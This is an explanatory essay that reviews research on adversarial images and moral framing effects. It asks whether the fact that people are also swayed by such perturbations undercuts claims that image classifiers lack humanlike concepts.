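# Human susceptibility to adversarial images and moral framing as a baseline for judging whether AI concepts are humanlike

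## The brittleness argument and the reply from human error

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns labels to pictures, such as "panda" or "school bus". Small, carefully computed changes to a picture can switch the label even when a person sees no difference. Some researchers infer that the network has not learned the human concept of a panda. Others answer that people also change their judgments when nothing relevant has changed, so by the same test people would lack human concepts. The dispute began with vision but has a parallel in ethics, where rewording a case can change what people want done about it.

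The best-known visual example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the network GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. The pattern shifted each pixel by roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

The ethical example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under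 the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

### The terms

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. A system is brittle to the extent that its verdicts tend to change under perturbation. People can be brittle as well as machines.

An adversarial image is one altered with an optimisation procedure so that a classifier gives it a wrong label, or a particular label the attacker chose. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and any change to a pixel shifts those probabilities slightly. The procedure uses these shifts to alter the image step by step towards one that the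 classifier mislabels. A perturbation budget keeps the image close to the original, typically by limiting the change to each pixel to a fixed amount, epsilon, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that this definition does not require the network to depart from human judgment or the alteration to be invisible. If it required either, nobody could make an adversarial image for people, and they would be immune by definition. Elsayed and colleagues instead take the human label of the unaltered picture as correct and assume that a small alteration does not change what the picture shows.

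A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is presented and not by any relevant fact about it. It violates a standard that Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance. Under this standard, if people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should give the same answer to both when they see them apart. Respondents who saw both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes still contradicted themselves, and they were still drawn to both answers when they reread the problem. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was more like a perceptual illusion than a mistake in arithmetic. The analogy leaves open whether sight and moral judgment go wrong for similar reasons.

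### What it takes to have a concept

Here, having a concept means being able to sort cases and to treat the right features as relevant to the sorting. Someone with the concept of a cow can tell cows from other things, and treats the animal's shape and build as relevant, but not the grass behind it. Someone with a moral concept such as wrongness can tell wrong acts from permissible ones, and treats harm or consent as relevant, but not the order in which a questionnaire lists the cases.

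A system can answer familiar cases correctly and still fail on unfamiliar ones because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in familiar cases without being what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows on pasture but fail when the cow stands on a beach. It also describes a toy case in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have used shape, the number of white pixels or position equally well. It used position, which no test on similar pictures could have shown. Its accuracy fell to chance only when the experimenters moved the shapes around.

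A high score on familiar cases is evidence of the ability to sort them, but very little evidence about which features the sorting depends on. To find out, one has to change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes.

### The argument

The case against humanlike concepts then runs as follows.

1. The system's verdict changes under a perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged.
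2. A system with the human concept would not change its verdict in this way.
3. So the system lacks the human concept.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version of the brittleness argument. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared what the networks had learned to a Potemkin village, convincing on naturally occurring pictures but fake elsewhere. They did not think the defect was permanent, and later in the paper they called the criticism of deep networks somewhat misguided, since such networks can at least represent functions that resist perturbation. Training one of their networks on adversarial images of handwritten digits cut its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

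People still make the argument in a more general form. *Reasons not to trust AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites adversarial inputs as a main piece of evidence that AI systems have "alien concepts", and adds that the problem remains even when a system otherwise seems to grasp the concept well.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is easy to grant for the panda but harder in ethics, where people can disagree about whether a new wording adds a relevant fact. Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Knowing what researchers think the perturbations do helps explain why people believed it.

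### Where adversarial images come from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every picture they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. After such changes, AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled a set of quite different photographs "ostrich".

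Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while far fainter adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial digits made against one small network also caused errors in 20.3% of cases on another with half as many units per layer, where stronger random noise caused none. Some adversarial digits even caused errors in networks trained on entirely separate data. The cause therefore had to lie at least partly in something the networks shared, rather than in a quirk of one network.

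Goodfellow and colleagues consider a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by epsilon in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by epsilon × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. A photograph has so many inputs that the sum can change a lot even when epsilon is tiny. This helps explain how an invisible change can have a large effect, but it does not show whether the directions in which networks are so sensitive mean anything.

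*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the correct label. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the perturbation budget allows. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in untouched pictures, but an adversary can turn the correlation negative. Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness, so it does not favour a tail or a pair of ears, which people naturally go by, over an equally predictive pattern that no one can see.

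In their main experiment, they took each training picture, picked a wrong class at random, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture as that class, so a picture that anyone would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher variant, they gave every picture of a class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class. The new network still got 43.7% right, which it could only have learned to do from the perturbations.

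The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They took a robust network, one trained on adversarial images so that small perturbations change its labels less often, and built a set of pictures that kept only the features it used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on that set had good accuracy both on clean pictures and under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every adversarial image. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that exploit no such features. A new network trained on those images learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that visible features leak into the relabelled pictures and account for a small part of the accuracy.

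This account supports the brittleness argument, because the network treats as relevant something no person would point to. But it also implies that the network is not merely confused, since the features do predict what is in the picture and count as brittle only relative to a notion of similarity that people chose. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use these features too if they could recognise them. If so, people and the network might differ in what they can see rather than in their concepts.

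The experiment cannot settle that. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial images as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, and a shortcut would be expected to succeed on ordinary test pictures. The features may also be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* calls them incomprehensible to humans, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from many networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, while others are artefacts of the dataset. The term "non-robust" may well cover several kinds of feature, only some of which would be evidence of a nonhuman concept.

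### The reply from human error

People have human concepts, so if they change their verdicts under perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged, premise 2 is false as it stands. The disease problem looks like such a case, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial images bias people's choices in the same direction as the networks' labels, though far more weakly. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the underlying mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a nonhuman system against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The remedy is a human baseline, a record of what people do on the same task with the same perturbations under comparable conditions.

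How much the reply from human error achieves depends on the conclusion drawn from it. People use "people do it too" to make at least three different claims.

The most modest claim is that brittleness alone proves nothing about whether a system's concepts are humanlike. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defends a version of this claim using a distinction from linguistics between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, what it knows or is able to do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. A network may likewise fail because of how it receives its input or which answers it may give. The claim requires only solid cases in which a creature that has the concept still changes its verdict, even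 if the effect is small. Brittleness that survives a fair test, however, would be evidence of a real difference. Firestone describes a chimpanzee whose trainers taught it sign language, in case only its vocal tract prevented it from speaking. It still failed to acquire the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference between chimpanzees and humans.

A bolder claim is that shared errors are positive evidence of shared concepts. To support it, people and machines would have to err on the same inputs and in the same direction, and by more than they would if the perturbation had simply made the input harder to read. Equal error rates are not enough, since two students can each miss a third of the questions on an exam without missing any of the same ones. Even errors that meet this standard have other possible explanations. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the agreement they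 found to statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to, and two systems can share such a sensitivity without sharing a concept. Similarly, a language model might reproduce a human framing effect because its training text contains that effect.

The last claim, that a system as flawed as people is good enough, is not about concepts. Supporting it requires evidence about how often people and the system err, how much harm their errors do, and how easily someone can provoke those errors on purpose. It also requires a judgment about how much error to accept in the task at hand. A particular worry is that an attack developed on one network may transfer to many others. In ethics, the human standard may also be too low. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences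 could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

### Why it matters for human values

The brittleness argument bears on the hope that an AI system trained to predict human text and behaviour will learn the concept of human values, because it could not predict people well without it. Its designers would then only have to direct the system at a concept it already has. *Alignment By Default*, another LessWrong essay, raises a difficulty with this. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict their behaviour perfectly and contain everything there is to know about their values, but it is unclear in what sense it would have learned those values. The non-robust features make this difficulty more serious, because they show that training for accuracy can produce it by means that people do not recognise. A system could agree with people about harm in every ordinary case while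 relying partly on the words people usually use to describe it. If brittleness is good evidence that a system is doing this, the hope is doubtful. If the modest reply is right, brittleness by itself does not refute the hope, but supporting the hope would still require something like the bolder claim that shared errors point to shared concepts.

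## Whether images made to fool networks also sway people

The reply that people make similar errors depends on cases in which the perturbations that mislead networks also change people's judgments. Such cases are hard to produce because the usual attack requires knowing how each pixel affects a classifier's output, and nobody knows how each pixel affects a brain's response. Researchers have instead designed images to fool networks, shown them to people and measured how much of the effect carries over.

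### An attack on ten networks at once

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a photograph of a cat "dog". The attacker alters the pixels step by step to reduce −log P(dog | X), which raises P(dog | X), the probability that the network gives to "dog" for the image X. Elsayed and colleagues moved each pixel by 2 levels per step, and set any pixel that had moved further than the limit, epsilon, back to that limit.

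An attack on a single network may exploit a quirk of that network. To find changes that work more generally, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together, using the average of the log probabilities they gave to a target class such as "dog". A tiny probability from one network lowers this average sharply, so the attack does best with changes that push all ten networks toward "dog". Earlier research had found that an image made to fool five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. A human viewer is another system whose inner workings the attacker has not seen, and changes that fool ten networks have a better chance of fooling a person too.

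For the main test, the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks. Their images also fooled two networks that were not used in the attack between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the pictures. The researchers also placed a simulated retina in front of the networks, which blurred the image increasingly towards the edges, as the eye does when someone sits at a known distance from a screen. This kept the attack from depending on detail a viewer would miss. The researchers suspected that the simulated retina was important for influencing people, but later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong benefit from it.

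### Pictures flashed on a screen

In the 2018 study, 38 people sat 61 cm from a monitor and pressed a button to classify pictures as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture stayed on the screen for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. People make mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered pictures, so a small additional effect could be detected. The short exposure also limits the brain's use of feedback connections, which the networks in the study lacked.

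The researchers set epsilon, the size of the perturbation, to 32. People could see a perturbation of that size on the screen, but the researchers judged that it did not change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture. They also excluded pictures that people could have sorted by colour or brightness alone, such as photographs with large green lawns, almost all of which showed dogs.

Most people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the clean ones: 29 of 35 for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for the vegetables. The drop in accuracy was modest, at less than 10% according to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020).

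To test whether people made mistakes only because noisy pictures are harder to read, Elsayed and colleagues ran a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and overall texture, but it no longer lines up with the cat's outline or the spider's legs, and it changed the answers of the two test networks in at most 1.5% of cases. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, and the difference was clear for the pets and the vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). So the strength of the noise does not explain the mistakes. But a perturbation that lines up with the picture might happen to cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version misses them.

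Another condition tests whether the perturbations only destroy information by making both available answers wrong. The subject might see an aeroplane, altered so that networks would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer, so a perturbation that only destroyed information would leave people at 50%. People chose the target class more often than that in all three image groups, and the effect was largest for spiders and snakes. The perturbations were slightly stronger in this condition, at epsilon 40, and they must have carried some information about the target class that people could use. The result does not show that anyone mistook the aeroplane for a dog, since "aeroplane" was not an available answer.

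The bias in this condition was significant only among faster answers. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation gave them some confidence. Slow answers may have come from people who saw nothing useful and guessed.

### Longer looks at smaller changes

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues is this same study, not a replication of it. It has the same 38 participants, with the same 35, 24 and 32 people in the three groups, and according to the paper's note on its data, the experiment "was originally presented" in 2018. Citing the two papers as independent evidence about flashed pictures therefore counts the same people twice. The later analysis gives a clearer idea of the effect's size. The adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval).

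The other experiments were new and used much smaller perturbations, with epsilon at 2, 4, 8 or 16, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies showed the original object equally well, so recognising it did not help. Nearly 400 people took part online in each experiment, and each person made 96 such choices. The researchers added eight trials with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered photograph of a dog beside one of a cat, and excluded people who got these wrong.

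In Experiment 2, the question was about a class the photograph already showed, such as a cat, which made it a natural question. One copy of the photograph had a perturbation that made networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other had one that made them less confident. People chose the first copy more often, at 3 to 5 points above an even split. But the perturbations could have had this effect simply by sharpening the first copy and blurring the second.

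In Experiment 3, people chose between two copies of a photograph when asked about a class that was not in it. The targeted copy carried a perturbation towards that class, and the other carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. People chose the targeted copy 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Perturbations of equal strength are not always equally visible, and a separate test found that the targeted copies looked more distorted. It also found that people were not choosing on that basis.

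Experiment 4 avoids both problems. The researchers altered one copy towards one class, such as cat, and the other towards a second, such as truck. In alternate blocks, they asked which copy looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the sharper or more distorted copy would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50% overall. People again scored 5 to 7 points above that. The weakness is that it is not obvious what it means for one of two omelettes to look more like a cat, and people may have understood the question differently. Such confusion would probably add noise without favouring the networks' answer, but it makes the choices harder to interpret, because a person could pick a copy for a faint texture like fur without the omelette looking any more like a cat.

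Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the altered images influence people and networks in the same direction. All four target conditions in each experiment gave results above chance, the bias grew with epsilon, and the researchers found no sign in Experiment 4 that a few unusual pictures were responsible. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

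Experiment 5 compared how strongly people respond to perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image and owe part of their design to research on animal vision. Self-attention networks, adapted from language processing, can relate distant parts of an image directly. In a version of Experiment 4 run with each kind, people chose the predicted copy 51.5% of the time for the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% for the self-attention ones, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers showed the two kinds of perturbation side by side, both aimed at the same class with epsilon at 16, people clearly preferred the self-attention version, by 10 to 13 points.

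That version followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and the self-attention network also relied somewhat more on shape when classifying. Veerabadran and colleagues take the preference as a sign that such networks represent images more as people do. But people might instead prefer perturbations with more visible structure, whatever the class. The two versions did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast, but that does not rule out this explanation. Asking about a second class as well, as in Experiment 4, would test it.

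### Two points against thirty-five

The most useful comparison comes from Experiment 4 at epsilon 2, where people chose the copy that the attack was meant to favour on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the images, given the same two alternatives, chose that copy on 85.3%. Chance is 50%, so the perturbation shifted people's choices by 2 percentage points and the network's by about 35.

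If the perturbation decided the answer on a share s of trials and the rest were coin tosses, the targeted copy would be chosen on a share 0.5 + s/2 of all trials. This gives an s of 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Real choices need not work this way, but the calculation shows roughly how rarely the perturbation would have to matter to produce the human result. If each participant's 96 choices were spread evenly over the four values of epsilon, 24 of them were at epsilon 2, and the effect amounts to half an answer more than the 12 expected from guessing. Detecting an effect this small takes hundreds of people, but with that many it was reliable in this experiment and in the two others like it.

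Boredom alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. Inattention does pull scores towards 50%, and Veerabadran and colleagues list it as a minor factor, but even if participants had guessed blindly on half of all trials, they would have scored only 54% on the rest.

*Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, gives the human bias as 2 to 3% at epsilon 2. Sohl-Dickstein also asks the audience to vote on one pair of images, and estimates that about 50% more hands went up for the targeted one. A single show of hands on a pair the speaker picked is a poor guide to the typical effect.

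This is a fairly good human baseline because people and the network made the same kind of choice about the same kind of images. The comparison is still uneven in two ways. The network received exact pixel values while people had to look at a screen, so some of the gap may come from the limits of the eye rather than from concepts. The task also took away people's main protection, which is that they can see what the object is. When participants had to name a single image, they made relatively few errors even at epsilon 16, whereas networks largely change their answer. The 52% figure therefore makes people look more like networks than they are in ordinary recognition.

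The bolder claim, that shared errors point to shared concepts, requires the same images to sway both people and networks. The evidence that they do is positive but weak. The researchers compared how strongly each image biased people with how strongly it biased a network that had not been used to make it. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, on a scale where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

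These figures may understate the agreement. Each experiment used 1,536 images, so each image received only about 24 human answers. Chance alone therefore shifts an image's score by about 10 points in either direction, which is more than the average effect, and this noise weakens any correlation. The figures may also overstate the agreement if the researchers pooled all four values of epsilon, as the number of images suggests, because part of the correlation could then arise from larger perturbations having more effect on everyone.

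Veerabadran and colleagues offer several reasons why people are much harder to sway than networks. Human experience is richer than any set of photographs, and people use their eyes for many purposes besides naming things. They also see a scene as separate objects in three dimensions, and the visual cortex has many feedback connections that common networks lack. For each reason, they cite research in which a corresponding change to networks, such as more training data or training on several tasks at once, made them more robust. If these explanations are right, much of the gap may reflect how particular networks were built and trained.

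### What extra time changes

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people whose time is limited but not people with unlimited time, and offered two possible explanations. The first is that feedback in the brain makes people more robust, in which case networks with similar connections might also become more robust. The second is that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, but to attacks that cannot be built using networks without feedback. This second possibility remains open. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that images made by attacking a robust network can mislead people even when they have extra time.

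The conclusion also needs qualifying. In 2018 the authors supported it only informally, by inviting readers to look at the pictures for themselves and surveying 13 people about one spider that subjects had often taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 new participants the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, and they still made more mistakes on the adversarial images, 13.5% against 8.9%. The gap of 4.6 points is within the 4 to 9 points found with flashed pictures, although the participants were different and the test used only one pair of animals. The researchers warn that some of the original effect may come from perturbations hiding important parts of the picture, since extra time does not help much when a feature is hidden.

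Experiments 2 to 4 show that adversarial images can influence people even without a short exposure. The flash and the paired pictures both keep the original object from determining people's answers, the flash by making it hard to see and the pairing by making it irrelevant. The simplest reading is that the perturbation always influences people slightly, but a clear view of the original object, such as a cat, nearly always overrides that influence.

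People and machines may still differ considerably. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons as finding that the two diverge systematically, whether or not viewing time is limited. Premise 2 of the brittleness argument is false if it means that someone with the concept of a cat never changes their verdict under an adversarial perturbation, since these experiments show that people can. They do not refute a weaker version, on which someone with the concept would rarely change their verdict when the cat is in plain view.

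### Guessing what a machine would say

Some of the most widely cited evidence that people and networks agree about adversarial images comes from asking people to guess a machine's answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that the machine names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". A person can do well at this task without being swayed by the images. For example, they can see that a machine might call a golden blob a bagel without being inclined to call it one themselves.

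Many of the pictures were fooling images, meaningless patterns that an algorithm had evolved until a network gave them a familiar label with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who made them, described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". In the first experiment, each participant saw 48 patterns and chose between the network's label for each and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. When the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the blob it labelled a bagel, most people still favoured the top-ranked one.

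Zhou and Firestone next offered all 48 labels at once, then tried coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with an adversarial texture. They usually measured the percentage of people who matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average person matched the network, which gives a very different impression.

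| Images and task | People above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
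| Coloured static: match one of eight images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random would get one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would report 45% agreement even if everyone guessed, because about 26% of people would get two or more matches by luck and about 37% would get exactly one. The actual figures were close to 90%. But none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the patterns, and for at least three quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often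 was not the network's.

The participants in the fourth row of the table were not asked to guess a machine's answer, which is the closest this study came to asking what people themselves saw. Their agreement with the network was practically the same as that of participants who were asked to guess, which suggests that the instruction to think like a machine made little difference. This does not show that people saw the patterns as the objects the network named, because they still had to choose one of the 48 labels and could not answer "nothing in particular". Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images. They point out that people distinguish between looking like a dog, as a cloud may, and looking to be a dog. A standard classifier cannot express this distinction, since it must pick a label for every image.

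### Which claim survives

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features to rule out unsuitable labels. Zhou and Firestone had the same concern and so included the network's second choice, but that is not always the label people find most tempting. Dujmović and colleagues therefore took ten patterns that the network had labelled with more than 99% confidence from a thousand options, and for each they picked three rival labels that fitted the visible features. For a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, the rivals were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On average, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the rivals were random.

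The choice of rival answers greatly affects the result, and the researchers picked them to make the task hard, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is a natural measure of agreement. The experiment shows that the patterns gave people enough information to narrow down the possibilities, but seldom enough to reach the network's answer.

The choice of image also matters. A separate group of 100 people looked at five patterns for each of the ten labels and picked the one most like the object and the one least like it. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. For patterns that a network took for handwritten digits, agreement was at or close to chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images by repeatedly adjusting random pixels until a network was more than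 99% confident. People asked which of three images matched a label did no better than guessing, and no individual image gave a result significantly above chance.

This last finding seems to conflict with Zhou and Firestone's result for coloured static, where people scored 29% against a chance rate of 12.5%. But the two sets of images were made using different procedures, and Zhou and Firestone mention that theirs often contained a small object near the centre. Their participants also improved over the eight trials. Zhou and Firestone attribute this to practice, but with eight labels for eight images, people could also have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

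Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda, and attributed this more to the limits of the eye than to a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, changes that people see clearly but disregard. The reply is sound for those attacks. For very faint perturbations, the limits of the eye may still be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the later results at epsilon 2 show that people do pick up a little of the signal.

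Firestone reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal eLife, which published its decision letter. In the letter, Firestone compares the dispute to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, that claim is false, even if nobody loses much. Similarly, the 2019 study set out to refute the claim that people can make nothing of fooling images, so it only needed to show that most people beat chance. Firestone quotes Nguyen as agreeing that "totally unrecognizable" may have been an overstatement.

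Firestone is right on this point, because even in the critics' own figures, average agreement is above chance in every row of the table. People can often tell which features of an adversarial image suggest the network's label. But the broader claim in the title of the 2019 paper, that humans can decipher adversarial images, is not true in general. Whether it holds depends on the images and on which other labels are available, and for some kinds of image it fails completely.

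Dujmović and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that people and current networks classify objects in fundamentally different ways. The reviewers objected that two networks may also disagree about adversarial images, and asked for evidence that people differ from networks more than networks differ from each other. The paper's final experiment used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose that label slightly less often than chance when the alternative labels fitted the visible features, so patterns that fool many networks do not necessarily sway people. But the researchers had selected these patterns because the networks agreed on them, and all ten networks were trained on the same photographs, from ImageNet. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people differ from networks in general or only from systems trained on those photographs.

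## Stronger effects from images designed with robust networks

Perturbations made with ordinary networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points, but those made with robust networks can have much larger effects. In one experiment, they made people name a different animal most of the time. Either people are much easier to fool than the earlier results suggested, or the altered pictures really do show a different animal.

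### What adversarial training changes

Robust networks owe their robustness to adversarial training. In ordinary training, the network receives a picture x with its correct label y, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training adds an attack before each adjustment. The attack searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer then reduces the loss on the altered picture x + δ. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

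max L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where f_θ is the network, L is the loss, and the maximum is over every δ the budget allows. Bartoldson and colleagues describe a common version with ten attack steps per picture, which makes each round of training about nine times as expensive.

An attack follows the gradient of the loss, which measures, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel changed slightly. In ordinary networks the gradient usually looks like static. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that after adversarial training the gradient lines up with things people can see, such as the edges of an object. The distinction between robust and non-robust features suggests why. Non-robust features are of little use in adversarial training, so the network has to rely on features that remain useful under attack, such as the shape of an ear. A later attack has to alter those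 features to change the network's classification.

According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients look most meaningful in networks with an intermediate level of robustness, and less so in networks that are weakly or excessively robust. The paper attributes this to the intermediate networks being relatively insensitive to changes that lead away from realistic images, and therefore sensitive mainly to changes that lead from one realistic image towards another. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) also found that training networks directly to have meaningful-looking gradients made them more resistant to attack.

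### Making people name a different animal

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such perturbations also work on people. They altered photographs from nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), using an ordinary version of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and three robust versions on each photograph. The budget limited the l2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Some perturbations only had to drive the network away from the correct label. Others had to produce a prescribed label, so they altered a photograph of a dog, for example, eight times, once towards each of the other categories.

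The 119 participants took part online and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern before or after it that could make it harder to see. They then chose one of nine buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle instead, so the researchers could estimate how often each person pressed a button at random and correct for it.

The most effective robust network was trained against perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 3. When images were altered using this network, with perturbations of norm up to 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a specific category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending the photograph with a real one from the target category,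 within the same limit, also had almost no effect, so the amount of change alone does not explain the result.

The ordinary network's failure doesn't contradict the small biases found earlier, because those experiments used stronger attacks or more sensitive tests. Here a single network designed the changes, and people could simply name the animal they saw.

The effect also appeared when the researchers started from arbitrary pictures collected from the internet and social media, with people choosing the prescribed category 55% of the time. When the researchers started from random noise, people chose it 70% of the time, although for some categories the resulting images often didn't make convincing pictures. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

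To compare people with machines, Gaziv and colleagues used a second robust network with the same design and training as the first but a different random starting point. This is fairer than using the network that designed the perturbations, because the attack had full access to that network and no access to anyone's brain. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did to be disrupted at the same rate. Robust training therefore closed most of the gap between people and this kind of network. As the work on gradients would suggest, perturbations designed with the networks trained with budgets of 1 and 10 were less effective on people, though the difference was smaller for the budget of 10.

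Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby images "wormholes" between categories. They do not claim that every photograph has a wormhole to every other category, and the 60% figure suggests that some do not exist or that the network could not find them. All the networks were versions of ResNet50, so a different design might find more.

### How large the changes were

A budget of 30 is hard to compare with the earlier experiments, which limited the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Gaziv and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1. Their pictures had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If the perturbation changes every value equally, each one moves by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, roughly 20 steps on the 0–255 scale.

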